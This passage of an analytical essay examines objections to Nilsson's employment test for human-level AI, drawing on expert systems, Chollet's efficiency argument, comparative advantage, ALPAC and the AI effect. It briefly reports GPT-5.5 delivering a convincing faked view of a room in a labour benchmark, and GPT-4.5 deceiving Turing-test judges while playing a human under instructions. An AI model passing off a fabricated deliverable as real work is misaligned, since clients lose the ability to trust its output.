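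XCON therefore did a skilled task acceptably for years, and would have earned some credit on Nilsson's test. But it could do nothing else. DEC commissioned a separate program, XSEL, to help its sales staff draw up orders, and a third, XSITE, helped to prepare customers' premises. The people who maintained XCON had no time to look after XSEL as well, so DEC had to train more. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account by one of DEC's AI staff, describes a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Graduates were expected only to keep the programs running, not to do AI research.

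Someone might have tried to pass the employment test by writing a separate program like XCON for every job. XCON took less than one person-year to reach the point where DEC could use it. At that rate, programs for all 1,500 jobs in Nilsson's catalogue would take about 1,500 person-years, which a large company could afford. Maintaining them would cost more. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and XCON grew to 2,500 rules as DEC changed its products. With only four maintainers per program, the 1,500 programs would need 6,000 people.

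The method would also have been hard to apply to most jobs. Configuring a computer consists of loosely connected stages, and a program that takes the components in the right order never has to undo a step. A marriage counsellor's work has no such stages. McDermott admitted that even the choice of computer had been lucky. DEC's older PDP-11 range had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them, and he doubted that R1 would have survived if he had started with it.

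Adams and colleagues answered the objection by changing the list to a few dozen fairly broad kinds of task, set in an environment the builders hadn't seen, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. Many of the tasks would involve learning. They argued that even a big switch statement would have to choose between programs that could each learn a great deal.

Language models have made this form of the objection obsolete for work on a computer. The same models attempted every occupation in GDPval, and the same agents attempted every kind of project in the Remote Labor Index, without anyone writing a set of rules for each. But the walking robot HALO still needs a person to prepare each new skill, so a robot that did several of Nilsson's manual jobs today would probably depend heavily on something like a switch statement.

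François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, broadened the objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) so that it also applies to one model that does many jobs. He argued that developers can "buy" skill by building their own knowledge into the system, as McDermott did with his rules, or by supplying more training data. As an extreme case, he described a program that stores a vast table of situations with the right action for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest one in the table. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it could do almost nothing in situations unlike those it had stored.

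His real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet concluded that a test should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, accounting for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met. Suppose two trainees both learn to process 95 per cent of a company's orders correctly, one after seeing 20 examples and the other after seeing 200,000. An employment test would score them equally, but the first would be a much better choice if the company needed somebody to learn payroll next week. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with almost the same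 title as Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but it accepts efficiency as one sign of intelligence, which is enough for the objection to work.

On this view, even passing the coffee test falls short. Chollet ranked it as "broad generalization", the ability to cope with the unforeseen within one field, such as housework. He reserved the word "generality" for coping with entirely new fields, as people can.

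The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In Chollet's terms, a machine that had merely bought its skills should be strong on familiar kinds of work and weak elsewhere. In late 2025, GPT-5 did far better on GDPval's office tasks than on the freelance projects, which fits that description. But GPT-6 Astra could direct a robot's search of an unfamiliar kitchen. Neither result measures efficiency, because nobody outside the companies knows how much related practice the models had in training. Chollet also wanted tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the machine, because otherwise the developers may have solved the problem themselves and passed the solution on to the machine.

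The objection therefore applies in part. A high score on a known list of jobs no longer suggests a separate program for each job, but it still doesn't show how much training a new job would take. An employer who only wants the known jobs done can ignore this, as Chollet allowed, but it matters when judging whether the machine is human-level.

### Human work is the wrong template

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, an invited conference talk of 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford compared AI with the history of flight. They recalled that early designers copied birds, sometimes down to the feathers and the beak, which was sensible while nobody knew how birds flew. The Wright brothers made progress by giving up imitation, splitting the problem into parts such as lift, stability and control, and solving each part by any means that worked. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of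 sound, though none can land on a branch.

Hayes and Ford concluded that AI should build tools to extend people's abilities instead of reproducing them. Critics called expert systems brittle because they worked only in their own field, but nobody complains that a lawnmower can only mow. Hayes and Ford looked forward to "useful idiot savants" for mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns.

The argument was aimed at the Turing test, and it loses some force against Nilsson's employment test, which a machine can pass without imitating anybody. The equivalent for flight would be a list of things birds do, such as crossing a sea or catching a fish, with no requirement to flap. That list would still leave out flying at three times the speed of sound. An employment test also leaves out work that no person could do, such as searching millions of web pages in a second.

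Hayes and Ford also thought that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless", because there is no shortage of people. This now looks wrong, because people use general assistants for drafting, tutoring and programming, often for work that another person could have done. Even without a shortage of people, a program is useful if it is cheaper than a person or available at midnight.

Ernest Davis applied the argument to jobs rather than conversation in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, his chapter for the OECD. He pointed out that word processors largely displaced typists without being able to feed in paper or change a ribbon. Typists were tested on speed and errors per page, which make no sense as measures of a word processor. Typists could also do things the software couldn't, such as telling the boss frankly that a letter was no good.

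Suppose a typist's job consisted of five tasks: typing from handwriting, retyping corrected drafts, feeding the paper, changing the ribbon and commenting on the letter. A tester in 1980 might have given the word processor one mark out of five, for the retyping. The software then made feeding the paper and changing the ribbon unnecessary, managers began typing their own letters, and the typing pool closed even though the machine had failed most of the tasks.

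Waymo's taxis are a recent case. They run without a driver, though the cars don't do a taxi driver's whole job, because the company's remote staff and gig workers do some of the chores.

Examiners also take ordinary human abilities for granted. In Davis's example from school science, a person who can explain what happens to the particles in melting iron can also say whether a watermelon can be folded, but programs that passed the tests could fail on the second kind of question. He warned against the "attribution error" of assuming that a machine that succeeds at a task understands what a person who succeeded at it would understand.

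His examples come from around 2020, and some are out of date. He mentioned a search engine that could name the largest American state and give the population of Alaska but couldn't give the population of the largest American state. Agents now carry out long chains of such steps. His warning has held up better. He noted that for computers, unlike people, producing a picture is often easier than interpreting one. GPT-5.5's faked view of a bathroom in the Remote Labor Index is an example. A human designer who handed over such a convincing view would almost certainly have known what the room looked like from the other side.

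The best reply to the whole objection is that a claim about human-level AI compares a machine with people. Chollet argued that any measure of intelligence needs a range of tasks, and that people are interested only in ranges that overlap with their own. An octopus controls its camouflage with great flexibility, yet few people think of this as intelligence. Human tasks are the right test of whether a machine can do what people can, even if they are a biased test of minds in general.

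This objection also applies only in part. It does not weaken Nilsson's test as a measure of human-level ability, but it does count against using a score to forecast how many people will lose their jobs, or treating a low score as a sign that an occupation is safe. Treating low scores that way would have wrongly suggested that word processors posed no threat to jobs.

### Price and demand decide who gets the work

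Herbert Simon made this point alongside his 1960 forecast, writing that people would keep the work in which their relative advantage was greatest. For example, suppose a firm has one machine and one clerk, Maria, and the machine is better at both of the firm's tasks.

| | Invoices checked in an hour | Calls answered in an hour | Invoices given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 12 | 6 | 2 |
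| Maria | 2 | 3 | about 0.7 |

The firm has 24 calls to answer in an eight-hour day. If the machine answers them, it needs four hours and checks 48 invoices in the other four, while Maria checks 16 during the day, for a total of 64. If Maria answers the calls, she is busy all day, but the machine checks 96 invoices. The firm checks 50% more invoices by giving the calls to Maria, even though she is slower at them, because the machine's time is better spent on invoices.

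The machine would rightly pass an employment test for both tasks, but Maria would still have a job. How much she could earn depends on the supply and price of machines. The example assumes that the firm has only one. If it can rent as many as it likes, an hour of Maria's work on the telephone saves half an hour of machine time. With machines at $60 an hour, her work is worth up to $30 an hour. If the price falls to $2, her work is worth no more than $1 an hour, which nobody can live on. Comparative advantage means there is always something useful for her to do, but it doesn't guarantee a wage she can accept. Simon's argument is strongest while machine time is scarce, and gets weaker as it becomes cheaper.

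Employment depends on demand as well as price, so software of the same ability can either reduce or increase the number of jobs. Suppose software lets a translator produce four times as many pages. If cheaper translation leads clients to order three times as many pages, a quarter of the translators will have no work. If clients order five times as many, agencies will need a quarter more translators.

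The US government commissioned a comparison of this kind in the 1960s. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of scientists under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reviewed about ten years of publicly funded research on machine translation, much of it from Russian. Its 1966 report found that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators, and about twice as expensive. People had to correct the output before it was much use, which took up the time the computer had saved. The committee also found no shortage of translators for the machines to relieve. American funding for the research then fell drastically.

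The machine translation systems ALPAC reviewed would have failed an employment test on quality alone. If they had translated as well as a person, they would have passed Nilsson's test, but ALPAC's conclusions about cost and demand would have been the same, and the government would still have had no reason to buy them.

Machine translation has since improved so much that by about 2020, Davis judged it "generally fine" between the main European languages, Japanese and Chinese. But checking and correcting the output of AI systems still takes a lot of time, a problem ALPAC had found in post-editing. Reviewing GPT-5's attempts at the GDPval tasks and redoing the poor ones would have used up most of the time the model saved.

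Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the modern version of this argument in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect diffusion to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after they rearranged their buildings and trained their workers differently.

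Narayanan and Kapoor use an American survey from August 2024 to illustrate the gap between how many people use AI and how much it raises output. About 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it saves a quarter of the time on that work, output per hour rises by 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

The same survey also provides evidence for the other side. In it, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that people had taken up generative AI faster than they had taken up personal computers or the internet. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, less than three years after its launch. A clerk with a web browser can try a chatbot immediately, whereas electric motors required new buildings.

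Workers can start using a chatbot in a lunch hour, but changing what firms produce takes longer. In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. Many employers encouraged their staff to use the tools, but users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time on average. They could rule out effects of more than 1 per cent on pay or hours.

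These figures describe people using chatbots in 2024, when agents could finish at most a small share of freelance projects. The best agent can now complete about two in five, and firms may respond differently to software that delivers finished work. The history of ALPAC is a reason to check cost before assuming they will. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and half of the projects had cost the client $200 or less.

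Progress since 2018 hasn't weakened this objection, which applies most strongly to definitions that include price or profit. The AI Impacts surveys require machines to work "more cheaply" than people, so a rise in the price of computing could delay high-level machine intelligence even if machines' abilities stayed the same. In Suleyman's test, an AI that runs a shop can fail because nobody wants its product. Nilsson avoided the problem by testing only ability, but a government that wants to know what will happen to wages also has to consider price and demand.

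### Passed milestones stop counting

The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied that this wasn't thinking. This pattern is known as the AI effect. Hayes and Ford report that the computer scientist Larry Tesler jokingly suggested defining AI as the part of computer science where things don't work properly yet. They also give an early example from the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal's description of his calculating machine astonished European scholars because it could do arithmetic, which few people could do at the time, though nobody now thinks of a pocket calculator as clever.

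If people always dismiss a test once a machine passes it, no test can settle whether a machine is human-level. A robot might pass the full coffee test, and people would soon explain why making coffee never mattered. Tests with a single pass mark, including Suleyman's million dollars and Goertzel's degree, are the most vulnerable to this objection.

Chollet replied that the critics are often right. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities useful for many other things, because nobody is born knowing chess. In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play chess, including planning, evaluating positions and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a champion program would need all of them. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, and its builders learned how to make a chess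 program but very little about human thought.

Chess lost its standing as a test because people had expected a champion program to have other abilities too, and it didn't. This suggests that a test's designers should write down, before anyone attempts it, what else a machine that passes ought to be able to do, so that others can tell a fair change of mind from an excuse. Chollet wanted the makers of AI tests to adopt a similar requirement from psychology, called validity. If a machine passes and then does everything the designers predicted, critics who still aren't impressed are moving the goalposts.

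Driving, like chess, came to seem less like a sign of human-level AI as machines got better at it, though the change was more gradual. Early competitions sent cars across a desert on a roughly specified course. When the organisers moved on to city streets, the teams could reuse much of their technology but had to rethink a lot of it, as Adams and colleagues noted. In 2019 Chollet thought that a car able to drive anywhere would show broad generalisation, and that no system had reached that level. Waymo's cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but few people regard them as human-level AI. This change of mind is fair too, because someone who imagined a driverless taxi in 1990 would probably have expected it to handle a power cut as a human driver does, and many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco couldn't.

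The Turing test is the clearest recent case. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-person version in their 2025 study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, judges chose it 73 per cent of the time, far more often than Turing had asked for. Yet the result did little to persuade researchers that human-level AI had arrived, and the following year's surveys and benchmarks went on measuring work.

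Some details of the study support two objections that Hayes and Ford had raised 30 years earlier. They argued that the game rewards a machine for deception, so that the winner would be an "artificial con artist", and in the study GPT-4.5 did much worse without its instructions to play a character. They also argued that judges' ideas of what is human keep shifting. At the Loebner Prize, some judges had taken a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs. In the 2025 study, judges chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, as the human 23 per cent of the time, and the far more capable GPT-4o only 21 per cent. Judges may now take a chatbot's tidy prose as a sign of a machine.

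The same thing happened to Chollet's own test, even though he had designed it so that developers could not get a good score simply by using more training data. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of coloured-grid puzzles whose rules must be worked out from a few examples. In 2019 Chollet argued that it could measure a human-like form of general intelligence. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76 per cent, roughly as well as people do, and Chollet said that this didn't amount to AGI. The foundation that runs the test released a harder version in March 2025, and o3 scored only a few per cent on it, although ordinary people could solve the puzzles. Models later did well on that version too, and the foundation has moved on to a third. By the standard of stated predictions, Chollet's first change of mind was fair, because a machine with human-like reasoning should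 not have done so badly on puzzles of the same kind. But this defence becomes a little less convincing with each new version.

The objection still applies to any test with one threshold. It applies less to Nilsson's fraction of jobs, partly because the score rises gradually and partly because a finished job keeps its value after people understand how the machine did it. Companies use payroll software even though they know it only follows rules. People can doubt that the Remote Labor Index represents all remote work without denying that its animations and floor plans are real work.
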